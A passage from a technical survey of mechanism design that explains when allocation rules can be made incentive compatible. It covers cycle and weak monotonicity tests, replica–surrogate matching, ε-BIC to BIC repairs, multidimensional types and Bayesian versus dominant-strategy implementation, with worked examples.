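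The algorithm still receives each of the three types a third of the time. If types are independent and each agent's values depend only on her own type, the other agents' prospects don't change. The designer can therefore repair the rule for each agent separately without undoing the repairs for the others.

If the types are not equally likely, a permutation would change how often the algorithm receives each type. Bei and Huang avoid this with a fractional assignment, in which the total amount assigned from each type and to each surrogate equals its probability. Suppose type 1 has probability 1/2 and the other two have probability 1/4 each. In the best assignment, type 2 gets surrogate 3, type 3 gets surrogate 1, and type 1 gets surrogate 1 or 2 with equal probability. The algorithm still receives type 1 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, but the agent's expected value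 rises from 2 to 2.75. Prices of 0 for A and C and 1 for B support the assignment and make type 1 indifferent between A and B.

### Matching an agent with copies of herself

When there are too many types to list, the designer can work with a sample. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) describes how to do this with *replica–surrogate matching*, a method from Hartline and colleagues. The designer draws m − 1 types at random from the agent's distribution and puts the agent's reported type in a random place among them. These m types are the replicas. She draws another m types as surrogates, works out how much each replica would value what the algorithm gives each surrogate, and finds the efficient matching between the two groups. She then gives the algorithm the surrogate matched with the agent's reported type.

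In effect, the agent competes with imaginary copies of herself. If she pays the value that the other replicas lose because of her presence, she has no reason to lie, because the matching gives her the best surrogate for her at these prices. When she is honest, her type is one more random draw, placed at random among the replicas. She is therefore equally likely to get any of the surrogates, so the type that reaches the algorithm has the same distribution as her true type.

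Sampling costs some welfare, because there may be no surrogate close to the agent's type. Hartline and colleagues' bound, as Dughmi and colleagues restate it, is for values between 0 and 1. The loss per agent is at most 2ε if

m ≥ 1/(2ε^(Δ+1)),

where Δ ≥ 2 is the *doubling dimension* of the type space, a measure of how many dimensions it effectively has. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the designer needs 4,000 replicas if Δ is 2 and 32 million if it is 5.

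The method also assumes that the designer knows exactly how much each replica values what each surrogate gets. If the algorithm's result depends on other agents' types, this value is an average over many possible cases, and computing it exactly can be intractable. Bei and Huang estimate it from test runs, so their mechanism is only *ε-BIC*: some types may still gain by lying, but by at most ε. Its expected welfare is at most ε below the algorithm's. For auctions in which no bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts, and with values scaled so that the largest is 1, this gives an ε-BIC mechanism that achieves almost half of the best possible welfare.

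Dughmi and colleagues use an example to show why relying on estimates can give an agent a reason to lie. A mechanism gives the agent a random object from one of two urns. Every object in urn A is worth 2 to her. Urn B contains objects worth 1 and objects worth 3, with slightly more of those worth 1, so its average is just below 2 and she should get urn A. A mechanism that estimates the averages from samples will sometimes choose urn B by mistake. She can prevent this by claiming that the objects worth 3 are worth nothing to her.

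Their solution is to choose an urn at random, with probability proportional to e^(λv), where v is the agent's expected value for the urn and λ is a large number. This needs no estimates. The probabilities maximise her expected value plus a bonus for randomness. Because the bonus does not depend on her type, there are payments that make truth-telling optimal.

The designer can choose with exactly these probabilities without knowing v. An object worth v on a scale from 0 to 1 can serve as a coin that lands heads with probability v, and so can a random object whose average value is v. The designer picks an urn at random and draws a number K from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. She then draws K objects from the urn and tosses the coin for each. If all the tosses are heads, which happens with probability e^(λ(v − 1)), the agent gets this urn. Otherwise she starts again. This procedure can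 take very long when λ is large, and Dughmi and colleagues give a faster one. With m urns, setting λ = (log m)/ε keeps the expected loss below ε.

They extend the idea to the whole matching by assigning the replicas one at a time and raising the price of surrogates that are filling up. The resulting mechanism is exactly BIC, loses at most ε of expected welfare per agent, and runs in time polynomial in the number of agents and in 1/ε^(Δ+1).

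### What the repair costs

Rematching protects welfare, but not necessarily revenue. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, give an example in which Bei and Huang's method loses all the revenue because the matching ignores the original payments. Daskalakis and Weinberg had adapted replica–surrogate matching in 2012 to turn an ε-BIC mechanism into an exactly BIC one while limiting the loss of revenue. Each surrogate comes with a fraction 1 − η of its original payment, and the matching uses values net of these payments. With n agents and original revenue R, the loss is at most ηR plus a term proportional to nε/η. Setting η = √ε makes both terms proportional to √ε. Conitzer and colleagues credit *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (2019) with a fast version that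 needs only samples of types and test runs of the mechanism. However, both the 2012 and 2019 methods can reduce welfare.

Conitzer and colleagues' method never lowers welfare. It works on each agent's type graph, alternating between lowering payments and rotating allocations around cycles of types that would gain by misreporting. The revenue loss is at most ε times the total number of types across all agents, or 0.2 for two agents with ten types each and ε = 0.01. Conitzer and colleagues prove that no method that preserves welfare can guarantee a smaller loss. Which of the two guarantees is better for the seller depends on the case, since their bound on the loss shrinks faster as ε falls but grows with the number of types.

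The number of types also limits how fast any repair can be. A buyer with one of two possible values for each of 30 goods has over a billion possible types, although 30 answers are enough to describe her. In *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors*, Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2019) study a single buyer whose values for n goods are independent and add up. The designer can run the algorithm but does not know which combinations of goods are feasible. They prove that any repair that runs the algorithm only a polynomial number of times must, for some algorithms, reduce expected welfare by a factor that grows like n^(1/4). A few bad cycles can be hidden among so many types that the designer will not find them, so to be safe the designer has to cut back what nearly every type receives.

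### Prices on realised outcomes

A random rule gives each type a lottery, and so far the payment has depended on the lottery. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Implementing Randomized Allocation Rules with Outcome-Contingent Transfers*, study payments that can depend only on the lottery's result. For example, a firm reports its finances to an auditor, who has some discretion over the published statement, and the government bases the firm's tax on the statement alone.

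Requiring the payment to depend only on whether the buyer gets the good, and not on her report, is more restrictive. Suppose she values the good at 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the rule gives it to her with a probability equal to her value. A payment of θ²/2 for a report of θ implements this rule. Suppose instead that she pays a price q if she gets the good and nothing otherwise. (Also charging her when she doesn't get it wouldn't help, because only the difference between the two payments affects her report.) If her value is above q, she wants the highest possible probability of getting the good, so she reports 1. If it is below q, she reports 0. Types 1/3 and 2/3 would both report honestly only if q equaled both of their values, so no q implements the rule.

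Liu and Wu's exact condition extends the cycle test. Let π(θ) be the list of outcome probabilities after a report of θ, let d(θ, θ′) = π(θ) − π(θ′), and let l(θ, θ′) be the misreport loss in expected value. Prices on outcomes exist if and only if

Σ λ(θ, θ′) l(θ, θ′) ≥ 0 for all non-negative weights λ with Σ λ(θ, θ′) d(θ, θ′) = 0.

When the weighted changes in probability cancel, so do the expected payments. These changes always cancel around a cycle, so cyclical monotonicity is still necessary, but they can also cancel without one. In the example, reporting 0 lowers type 1/3's probability of getting the good by 1/3, and reporting 1 raises type 2/3's probability by 1/3. The changes cancel even though the two misreports do not form a cycle. The misreport losses are 1/9 and −2/9, which sum to −1/9, so the rule cannot be implemented.

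The condition can also be stated geometrically. Each pair of types gives a point with horizontal position d and height l. Prices exist if and only if the highest convex surface that lies nowhere above these points is at or above zero where d = 0. If the surface is below zero there, its depth is the gain from lying that remains under the best prices. In the example the depth is 1/18, and when the price is 1/2, types 1/3 and 2/3 can each gain that much by lying.

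Liu and Wu also show that cyclical monotonicity is still sufficient when there are at most three types or when the rule's lotteries are linearly independent. Linear independence is sufficient because it lets the designer choose outcome prices that produce any expected payments she wants. It requires at least as many outcomes as types, so a government that taxes firms on a coarse rating has much less freedom to set expected payments than one that uses detailed accounts.

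### When utility is not linear in money

Everything so far assumes that utility is value minus payment. This assumption fits poorly if a person is risk-averse or if her willingness to pay depends on how much money she has left. Without the assumption, payments no longer cancel when we add the inequalities, and total monetary value no longer determines which matchings have prices. The equivalence with competitive equilibrium still holds, because it requires only that no type prefers another type's allocation at its price. Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson used this in 2018 to connect implementable rules with stable matchings, in which no two parties would both rather be matched with each other. Fahli and Galichon describe a growing theory of "equilibrium transport" for such cases, which replaces maximising total value with conditions on the utilities that each matched pair can reach.

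*(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) extends the cycle test to this setting. A chain starts with one type and a fixed payment for her. The second type's payment makes her indifferent between her own allocation and payment and the first type's. The third type's payment makes her indifferent in the same way between her own and the second type's, and so on. The chain passes if the first type does not prefer the last type's allocation and payment to her own. Tian and Hu prove that a rule is implementable if and only if there is some type and starting payment from which every chain passes. They assume that money can compensate for any difference between outcomes, which excludes outcomes so bad that no sum would make up for them.

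The starting payment makes no difference when utility is linear, but here it can matter. Suppose one buyer type will always pay up to 4 for a good, while another starts with 10 and will pay up to half of what she has left after any fee. The rule gives the good only to the second type. Without a fee, any price between 4 and 5 works. If the designer charges both types a fee of 4, the second type has 6 left and will pay at most 3, so any price she accepts also attracts the first type. Nöldeke and Samuelson call a rule *strongly implementable* if it can be implemented from every starting payment of every type, so the rule in this example is implementable but not strongly implementable.

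The result is simpler if both types and outcomes have a natural order and higher types are always willing to pay more for a higher outcome. A rule is then implementable if and only if higher types never receive lower outcomes. Nöldeke and Samuelson proved this for types and outcomes that fill intervals of numbers, and Tian and Hu proved it for any ordered sets.

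## When comparing types two at a time is enough

An allocation rule satisfies *weak monotonicity* if the misreport losses of any two types add up to at least zero:

l(θ, θ′) + l(θ′, θ) ≥ 0 for every pair of types.

In other words, the change from g(θ) to g(θ′) must be worth at least as much to θ′ as to θ. Checking this condition by hand is far easier than checking every cycle, but the condition is not always sufficient, as we saw with the three-type rule. Whether it is sufficient depends on how the types are arranged, how values vary with the type, and how many allocations there are.

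### Ordered types

Suppose that both types and allocations are ordered from low to high. Values have *increasing differences* if a higher type always gains more from moving to a higher allocation. For example, a buyer who values each unit at θ gains 2θ from two extra units, and this gain grows with θ. When values have increasing differences, Tian and Hu's result for ordered types implies that a rule is implementable if and only if it is non-decreasing.

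A rule that gives a low type more than a high type cannot be implemented, for the same reason as the rule that gave a good only to the low type.

For the converse, number the types from 1 to N and take a non-decreasing rule. Let step k be the change from type k's allocation to type k + 1's. Higher types value this step at least as much as lower types do, so the designer can set its price between type k's value and type k + 1's. Every type above k then values the step at its price or more, and every other type values it at its price or less. Each type is therefore willing to buy every step up to her own allocation and stop there.

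If the prices in this argument satisfy the constraints between neighbouring types, they satisfy all the others too. With a hundred types, the designer can check 198 inequalities instead of 9,900. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024), in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, credit this result to Alexey Malakhov and Rakesh Vohra and prove it for both dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive-compatible auctions. Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010), in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, trace the continuous version to a 1981 paper by Myerson, who used it to find the auction that earns the most from selling a single item.

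Under increasing differences, the direct arc between two non-adjacent types in the type graph is at least as long as the path through the types between them. Replacing each such arc of a cycle with that path therefore never lengthens the cycle. The new cycle goes up from type k to type k + 1 as often as it comes down from k + 1 to k, so its length is the sum of the lengths of two-type cycles. If no two-type cycle has negative length, then no longer cycle does either.

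The argument assumes that prices can take any value. In *Screening with Discrete Types and Discrete Contracts*, Francetich and Schipper (2026) study a buyer who can pay only whole units of money and wants suppliers to strictly prefer honesty. If one supplier's cost is 2 per unit and another's is 3, the payment for one extra unit must be strictly between 2 and 3, which rules out every whole number. The payment for two extra units must be strictly between 4 and 6, so 5 works. When costs are also whole numbers, the outputs of neighbouring types must therefore differ by at least two units.

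### When increasing differences fail

Increasing differences can fail for ordinary reasons. *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing* (Araujo, Parra and Vieira, 2026) describes a buyer who does not know a supplier's size. Larger suppliers have higher overheads but cope better with congestion, so producing a little more costs them more than it costs small suppliers when output is low, and less when output is high.

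The next table shows how much three types value each quantity relative to receiving nothing, scaled to whole numbers. The types come from one of the families of preferences in their paper.

| | Value of half a unit | Value of a full unit | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low type | 20 | 40 | Nothing |
| Middle type | 21 | 47 | Half a unit |
| High type | 17 | 44 | A full unit |

The rule gives the low type nothing, the middle type half a unit and the high type a full unit. It is increasing, and suitable prices exist for each pair of types taken alone, but no prices work for all three. The first half-unit must cost between 20 and 21 so that the middle type buys it and the low type does not. The second half is worth 26 to the middle type and 27 to the high type, so it must cost between 26 and 27. The full unit therefore costs at least 46. With only the low and high types, it would have to cost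 between 40 and 44, so at 46 the high type would rather have nothing. The constraints between neighbouring types do not imply the one between the low and high types here, because the high type values the first half-unit less than the middle type does.

With a continuum of types, Araujo and colleagues give an exact condition. Let v_qθ(q, θ) be the rate at which the value of a little more output changes with the type. A rule q(θ) is implementable if and only if, for every two types θ₁ and θ₂,

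∫ ∫ v_qθ(ξ, t) dξ dt ≥ 0,

where t runs from θ₁ to θ₂ and, for each t, ξ runs from q(θ₁) to q(t). The integral is what type θ₂ gains by being honest instead of claiming to be θ₁. Although the condition compares two types at a time, it is not weak monotonicity, because the integral depends on what all the types in between receive.

In the family behind the table, v_qθ = q + 0.1 − θ, types lie between 0 and 1, and the rule is q(θ) = θ. For two types a distance Δ apart, the losses from each misreporting as the other sum to 0.1Δ², so every pair satisfies weak monotonicity. But the higher type's gain from reporting truthfully is Δ²(0.05 − Δ/6), which is negative when Δ is more than 0.3, so pairs that far apart violate the exact condition.

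Where v_qθ is negative, an implementable rule must be non-increasing. Araujo and colleagues show that the best contract can then differ considerably from the usual one. In some cases, a contract that skips a range of quantities is better than every continuous contract.

### Types with several dimensions

No single number ranks a buyer interested in several goods against other buyers, so her type can instead be a list of her value for each possible outcome. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per outcome. A set of such points is *convex* if it contains the line segment between any two of its members. Saks and Yu (2005), in *Weak monotonicity suffices for truthfulness on convex domains*, proved that if the set of types is convex and there are finitely many outcomes, every deterministic rule that satisfies weak monotonicity is implementable. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues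 (2006), in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation*, proved the same for many particular convex sets. When there are several agents and the mechanism must be DIC, the theorem applies to each agent separately for every combination of the others' reports.

The designer needs one price for each outcome. Types on the boundary between those who receive A and those who receive B must be indifferent, so the price difference equals the difference in their values for A and B. Weak monotonicity ensures that this difference is the same everywhere on the boundary. Where the regions for A, B and C meet, a single type is indifferent among all three, so the three price differences are consistent. Because a convex set of types has no holes, any longer chain of price comparisons that returns to its starting point can, roughly speaking, be broken into small loops around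 such meeting points.

If the set has a hole, the boundaries may never meet. Ashlagi and colleagues construct a rule on the whole plane except the inside of a triangle. In one version, type (x, y) values outcome A at y, B at (y − x)/2 and C at 0, and the missing triangle has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (½, ½). The rule is:

- A if y ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ 1,
- B if y ≥ x and x + y ≤ 1,
- C if y ≤ 0 and y ≤ x,

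with ties broken either way on the boundaries. Every pair of types passes. But the boundary between A and C requires these outcomes to have the same price, and so does the boundary between B and C, while the boundary between A and B requires A to cost ½ more than B. If the types inside the triangle existed, weak monotonicity would already have exposed the problem, because any outcome given to one of them would make some pair fail.

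Ashlagi and colleagues prove a near-converse to the Saks–Yu theorem by shrinking this picture to fit inside a gap and using a similar construction in higher dimensions. If the set of types has at least two dimensions and is still not convex after its boundary points are added, then some weakly monotone rule with finitely many different allocations is not implementable. The allocations can be lotteries, whose probabilities may sum to less than 1. If the probabilities must sum to 1, only differences between a type's values matter, and the same test applies after subtracting each type's average value from all its values.

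The converse is only a near one because it shows that weak monotonicity is insufficient for some rule, which may not be a rule the designer cares about. *Characterizing implementable allocation rules in multi-dimensional environments* (Berger, Müller and Naeemi, 2014) discusses an example from Vohra in which a buyer can receive either or both of two goods but values having both no more than having the better one. Her possible lists of values do not form a convex set, yet weak monotonicity is sufficient for every deterministic rule.

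### Finitely many types always leave gaps

A finite set with more than one type is never convex, because it omits the points on the line segments between its types. Weak monotonicity is still enough for implementation if the types lie on a single line and values are linear in the type, because the argument for ordered types applies. Otherwise, the result of Ashlagi and colleagues implies that some weakly monotone rule on those types cannot be implemented.

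The convex theorem still helps explain what goes wrong on a finite set of types. The *convex hull* of such a set contains all weighted averages of its types. When values are linear in the type, a single-agent rule is implementable on the finite set if and only if it extends to an implementable rule on the convex hull.

Payments that make honesty optimal for every type in the hull also make it optimal for the original types. Conversely, if payments implement the rule on the original types, we can extend the rule to the hull by offering every type the resulting menu of allocations and prices and letting each choose her favourite item. An original type can still choose her own allocation, because honesty was already optimal for her. Each new type gets the item that is best for her at those prices, so she has no reason to imitate another type either.

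If a rule cannot be implemented on the finite set of types, then no extension of it to the types in between can be implemented either. In the three-type example, the average of the three types values A, B and C at 5/3 each. Suppose she gets A. Then A can't cost more than C, or she would take C instead. But type 3, who is supposed to get C, would take A unless A cost at least 1 more than C. Giving her B causes the same conflict with type 1, and giving her C causes it with type 2. So every pair of original types passes the two-type test, but whichever item the average type gets, she and one of the original types fail it.

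With several agents, extending a mechanism to the types in between is harder. Lundy and Fu (2020), in *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces*, ask when a DIC mechanism for finitely many types can be extended to their convex hulls. This is always possible if the designer can give agents less than planned. When one agent reports an in-between type, the designer can let her choose from her menu and give everyone else nothing, so that nobody else can gain by reacting to her. The designer cannot do this when, for example, every job must be assigned to a machine or every family must be housed. For such a setting, Lundy and Fu construct a two-agent mechanism that is DIC on finitely many types but has no DIC extension, even a random one.

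This matters for designers who compute a mechanism from a sample of types drawn from a continuum. The mechanism may be truthful for the sampled types but impossible to extend truthfully to the rest. Lundy and Fu also give an example in which the revenue computed from the sample is arbitrarily many times what any mechanism for the full set can earn, because people whose types lie between the sampled ones must also be willing to take part.

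### A rule that turns

Some rules pass for every pair of types by a wide margin and still fail. Suppose a buyer's values for two goods are 2 + t₁ and 2 + t₂, where t = (t₁, t₂) is one of n points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Let J be the operation that turns a vector anticlockwise by 90 degrees, so Jt = (−t₂, t₁). The rule gives her the two goods with probabilities

x(t) = (½, ½) + c(t + sJt),

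where c is small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. If s is zero, a buyer who values a good more is more likely to get it. If s is positive, the rule also turns every buyer's allocation anticlockwise, away from what she wants most.

For two types t and t′, the misreport losses sum to

(t − t′)·(x(t) − x(t′)) = c|t − t′|² + cs(t − t′)·J(t − t′) = c|t − t′|².

The term with s is zero because rotating a vector by 90 degrees makes it perpendicular to the original. Every pair of types therefore satisfies the pairwise condition with strict inequality, however large s is.

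Now let each type claim to be her clockwise neighbour, at an angle φ = 2π/n. The constants 2 and ½ cancel around the cycle. The remaining part of each misreport loss is c(1 − cos φ − s sin φ), so the cycle has length

nc(1 − cos φ − s sin φ).

This is negative whenever s is greater than tan(π/n). For s = 1, the lengths are as follows.

| Number of types | Cycle length, as a multiple of c |
|---|---|
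| 3 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.30 |
| 10 | −3.97 |
| 100 | −6.08 |

With s = 1, the rule turns each allocation 45 degrees too far. When there are five types, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so the clockwise neighbour's allocation is only 27 degrees off in the other direction, and each buyer prefers it to her own. Apart from constants that cancel, each neighbour's allocation would therefore need a higher price than the buyer's own. This can't hold all the way around the circle, so no suitable prices exist. With four types, the neighbour's allocation is exactly as far off as the buyer's own, and suitable prices do exist.

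Checking somewhat longer cycles does not solve the problem. In *Relaxation systems and cyclic monotonicity*, a paper on electrical circuits, Chaffey, van Waarde and Sepulchre (2023) restate Edgar Asplund's theorem that a linear rule passes every cycle of up to n types if and only if it turns allocations by at most 180/n degrees. A rule that turns them by one degree therefore passes every cycle of up to 180 types but fails on some cycle of 181.

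The Saks–Yu theorem does not cover either natural form of the example. With n types, there are finitely many allocations, but the set of types is not convex. If the types fill the whole disc, the set is convex, but the rule uses infinitely many lotteries. Random rules can easily do this even with only two goods. Under Bayesian incentive compatibility, even a deterministic rule can in effect give an agent infinitely many lotteries. She cares about her chance of getting each good, averaged over the other agents' types, and this chance can be different for each report she might make.

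### Path independence

Müller and colleagues identify the condition that is needed in addition to weak monotonicity when types are independent, each agent's set of types is convex, and values are linear in the agent's own type. Let x(t) be agent i's expected allocation when she honestly reports t, defined precisely as the coefficients that multiply her type in her expected value. The rule is implementable in the Bayesian sense if and only if it satisfies weak monotonicity in expected values and x is *path independent*, meaning that the integral ∫ x(r)·dr between any two types is the same along every route.

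This integral measures how an honest agent's expected utility changes with her type. If her type changes by dr, her utility changes by x(r)·dr, because slightly changing her report has no first-order effect on her utility when honesty is optimal. Her utility at each type is a single number, so the integral between two types must be the same along every path.

The turning rule violates this. Going once anticlockwise around the circle gives a total of 2πcs, so an agent's utility would have to be higher by this amount when we return to the starting type. For s = 1 this is about 6.28c, the size that the negative cycles in the table approach as the number of types grows.

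If x changes smoothly with the type and there are two goods, path independence has a simple form:

∂x₁/∂t₂ = ∂x₂/∂t₁.

A higher value for good 2 must have the same effect on the chance of getting good 1 as a higher value for good 1 has on the chance of getting good 2. Under the turning rule, the first effect is −cs and the second is +cs. When types are one-dimensional, there is only one route between any two types, apart from backtracking, so the condition always holds.

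Path independence is not sufficient without weak monotonicity either. The rule x(t) = c − t, where c is a constant, is path independent but gives buyers less of what they value more.

To prove that the two conditions together are sufficient, Müller and colleagues use the same kind of argument as for ordered types. With linear values, weak monotonicity makes a direct arc at least as long as a path through types on the line segment between its ends. As more intermediate types are added, the length of the path approaches a difference in honest values plus an integral of x along the segment. Around a cycle, the differences in value cancel, and the integrals sum to zero by path independence because the segments form a closed loop. Therefore, no cycle has negative length.

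The proof also yields the payments. If V(t) is the expected value that type t gets from an honest report and a is an anchor type whose expected payment is zero, then type t's expected payment is

V(t) − V(a) − ∫ x(r)·dr,

where the integral runs from a to t along any route. This is the several-dimensional counterpart of Myerson's formula. It requires a convex set of types, so for finitely many types the designer still has to test cycles, using expected misreport losses when there are several agents.

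### Other types, values and allocations

Later work relaxes each of the assumptions behind these theorems. Berger and colleagues allow values to be any continuous function of the type. They start from a convex set of types rather than from lists of values for two reasons. First, the lists can be very long. If a buyer's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it, then with ten goods her type has ten dimensions, but her list has 1,023 bundle values. Second, values need not be linear in the type, for example when people judge outcomes against a reference point, and a convex set of types can then produce a non-convex set of lists.

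Berger and colleagues prove that a rule is implementable if and only if it is implementable on every two-dimensional convex subset of the types. A rule that fails in ten dimensions therefore fails on some two-dimensional slice, as the turning rule does in the plane. If there are finitely many outcomes, checking line segments is enough. For linear values, weak monotonicity guarantees implementability on every segment, which gives a short proof of the Saks–Yu theorem. Weak monotonicity does not guarantee this for other values, so the designer must check longer cycles even along a line.

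Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, keep linear values and finitely many outcomes but drop convexity. Their main requirement is that the set of types be *simply connected*, meaning that it is in one piece and any loop in it can be shrunk to a point without leaving the set. The plane with a missing triangle is not simply connected, because a loop around the triangle cannot be shrunk to a point without crossing it. They also require the region of types associated with each outcome to be in one piece, and the gain from a distant misreport to be no larger than the combined gains from a chain of misreports between neighbouring regions.

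Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy apply the result to *gross substitutes*, preferences under which a higher price for one good never makes the buyer want less of another. Economists use these preferences widely in auction and matching theory. The set of such preferences is not convex, and Vohra's two-good example had left open whether weak monotonicity is sufficient for implementation on it. They prove that it is sufficient for deterministic rules. Ashlagi and colleagues had listed gross substitutes among the sets where weak monotonicity is not sufficient, but their result includes random rules, so the two findings are compatible.

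In *Convex Choice*, Kartik and Kleiner (2026) identify a condition on values that makes the problem manageable in several dimensions. Preferences have *convex choice* if, for any menu, the types for whom a given item is the unique favourite form a convex set. When payments are possible, this means that the difference in value between any two outcomes either never rises or never falls as the type moves in one direction along a straight line. Kartik and Kleiner prove that if values are continuous and have this property, every weakly monotone rule with finitely many allocations is implementable on a convex set of types, even when values are far from linear.

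For example, suppose types are the places where people live and outcomes are two possible sites for a library, 2 kilometres apart. If a person's value for a site is minus the square of their distance from it, the difference in value between the sites changes at a constant rate along any straight road, so the condition holds. If the value is minus the distance itself, the condition fails. On a road through the second site at right angles to the line between the sites, a person living at the second site values it at 2 more than the first, while people far away in either direction are almost indifferent.

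If no type is ever indifferent between two items, convex choice is also the exact condition under which local checks are enough. To confirm that two types don't gain by imitating each other, one then only has to check nearby types along the segment between them.

Convex choice is far more restrictive when agents choose among lotteries. Suppose that every point in the space is a possible type, that values are differentiable and that no type is indifferent among all lotteries. Kartik and Kleiner prove that convex choice then holds only if a single weighted sum of the type's components determines the agent's preferences, which makes the problem one-dimensional, or if the preferences can be represented by a utility function that is linear in the type, plus a term that does not depend on the type. With several agents and Bayesian incentive compatibility, each report leads to a lottery over outcomes,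 because the agent does not know what the others will report. This may explain why so much of the theory for several dimensions assumes linear values.

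## Several agents with independent types

With several agents, what each agent receives depends on everyone's reports, and she must choose her own knowing only how likely the others' are. If types are independent, the cycle test still works. The designer averages each misreport loss over the others' types, then runs the test once for each agent.

### One cycle test per agent

Suppose everyone else tells the truth. Agent i's expected payment after a report of r is then

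p̄ᵢ(r) = E[ pᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ) ].

Because types are independent, agent i has the same belief about θ₋ᵢ whatever her type, so p̄ᵢ(r) depends on her report and not on her true type. It is a single unknown number for each report, like the payment in the single-agent problem.

The BIC inequalities become

p̄ᵢ(θᵢ) − p̄ᵢ(θ′ᵢ) ≤ l̄ᵢ(θᵢ, θ′ᵢ),

where l̄ᵢ(θᵢ, θ′ᵢ) is the misreport loss averaged over θ₋ᵢ. They have the same form as the inequalities for a single agent, so Rochet's proof carries over. Müller and colleagues conclude that a rule is implementable by a BIC mechanism if and only if no agent's type graph has a negative cycle when the arcs have these average lengths.

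Each agent can be tested separately, because one agent's payments do not appear in another's inequalities. Shortest paths give the expected payments p̄ᵢ, and the designer can charge p̄ᵢ(r) for a report of r, whatever the others report. She can also let the payment vary with the others' reports, as long as it averages p̄ᵢ(r).

When values are private, meaning each agent's values depend only on her own type, DIC requires a separate type graph for every combination of the others' reports. The length of a cycle in the BIC graph is the average of its lengths in the DIC graphs. A cycle can therefore have negative length for some of the others' reports and still have nonnegative length in the BIC graph.

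Calculating the averages can take longer than testing the cycles. With eleven agents who each have ten possible types, every average covers ten billion combinations of the other agents' types, while the cycle test for one agent takes about a thousand steps.

### A trade pattern that works only on average

In the following example, a buyer values a good at 1 or 2, and the seller's cost of supplying it is 0 or ½. All four combinations are equally likely.

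| | Seller's cost is 0 | Seller's cost is ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value is 1 | Trade | No trade |
| Buyer's value is 2 | No trade | Trade |

The buyer trades with probability ½ whatever she reports, so neither type expects to gain or lose by misreporting. The same is true of the seller. Under one payment rule that works, the buyer pays the seller ½ whatever they report and whether or not they trade. The buyer's expected gain is then 0 if her value is 1 and ½ if it is 2, and the seller's is ½ or ¼, depending on the seller's type.

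No payments make the rule DIC. When the seller's cost is 0, only the low-value buyer gets the good, so the extra payment for getting the good would again have to be both at most 1 and at least 2. The buyer's two misreport losses sum to −1 against this seller and to +1 against the other, so the average sum is zero.

The constant payment therefore works only while the buyer does not know the seller's cost. If she knew the cost was 0, she would report a value of 1 to get the good, whatever her true value. If she knew it was ½, she would report 2.

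### Keeping the rule or keeping the payoffs

A designer who wants the robustness of DIC can try to keep the allocation rule and change only the payments. Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992), in *Dominant strategy implementation of Bayesian incentive compatible allocation rules*, studied when this is possible. With one-dimensional types, the rule generally must be monotone in each agent's own report, whatever the others report. The crossed trade pattern fails this condition because the buyer sometimes loses the good by reporting a higher value.

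The designer can also look for a different rule that leaves everyone equally well off. Two mechanisms are *payoff-equivalent* if they give every type the same interim utility and yield the same expected total surplus. In *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, Manelli and Vincent (2010) proved that, in auctions of a single good, a DIC mechanism can reproduce the interim trade probabilities and expected payments of any BIC mechanism.

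In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues extended payoff equivalence to any finite set of alternatives and to discrete as well as continuous types. They assume that types are independent and that agent i with type x values alternative k at aᵢᵏx + cᵢᵏ, where aᵢᵏ ≥ 0. This setting covers public goods, bilateral trade and many auctions of several goods.

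In the trade example, the buyer and seller trade with probability ½ under the replacement mechanism, whatever they report, and the buyer still pays the seller ½. Reports have no effect, so the mechanism is DIC. Every type still trades half the time and pays or receives the same amount as before, and the expected surplus is still 5/8.

We can find this replacement by smoothing the original rule. Lowering the probability of trade from 1 to 1 − ε in the two cells with trade, and raising it from 0 to ε in the other two, keeps the average of every row and column at ½. The sum of the squared probabilities is smallest at ε = ½, where all four equal ½.

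Gershkov and colleagues apply the same idea to the general case. For each agent, they take the number that multiplies her type in her expected value, which for a buyer is her probability of getting the good. They fix the average of this number for each of her types and the overall probability of each alternative. Among the rules that satisfy these constraints, they choose the one that minimises the expected sum of the squares of these numbers.

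To see why the result is monotone, suppose all types are equally likely and a higher report by some agent lowers her number against certain opponents. BIC requires that her average not fall, so the higher report must raise her number against some other opponents. In both places, the designer can mix a little of the outcome after the low report with the outcome after the high report. Mixing in the right proportions leaves all the averages unchanged but brings the numbers closer together. This lowers the sum of squares, so a rule with such a reversal cannot minimize it. Gershkov and colleagues extend the argument to other distributions.

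### What payoff equivalence leaves out

The new rule may defeat the purpose of the old one. Gershkov and colleagues describe two firms that want the same cost-saving innovation, and a regulator who blocks the sale if their savings are too unequal, since the stronger firm could drive out its rival. Suppose the savings are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the regulator allows the firm with the larger saving to buy only if the gap is at most 0.4. This rule is BIC but not DIC, because against a rival with a saving of 0.4, a firm wins if its own saving is 0.7 but gets nothing if it is 0.9.

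In the equivalent DIC mechanism, each firm gets the innovation with a probability equal to the smaller of its saving and 0.4, regardless of its rival's saving. The firms' expected profits and the total surplus are the same as before. But if the savings are 1 and 0.1, the innovation goes to one firm or the other half the time, although the regulator wanted to block every such sale.

Even an agent's own chances of each alternative can change. In another of their examples, a town with two residents can build a tunnel, a bridge or neither. Each resident's need for a crossing is low or high with equal probability, and a higher need raises the value of both projects equally.

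| | Both needs low | One low, one high | Both needs high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: tunnel | 5% | 5% | 65% |
| Original: bridge | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Replacement: tunnel | 15% | 30% | 5% |
| Replacement: bridge | 10% | 5% | 40% |

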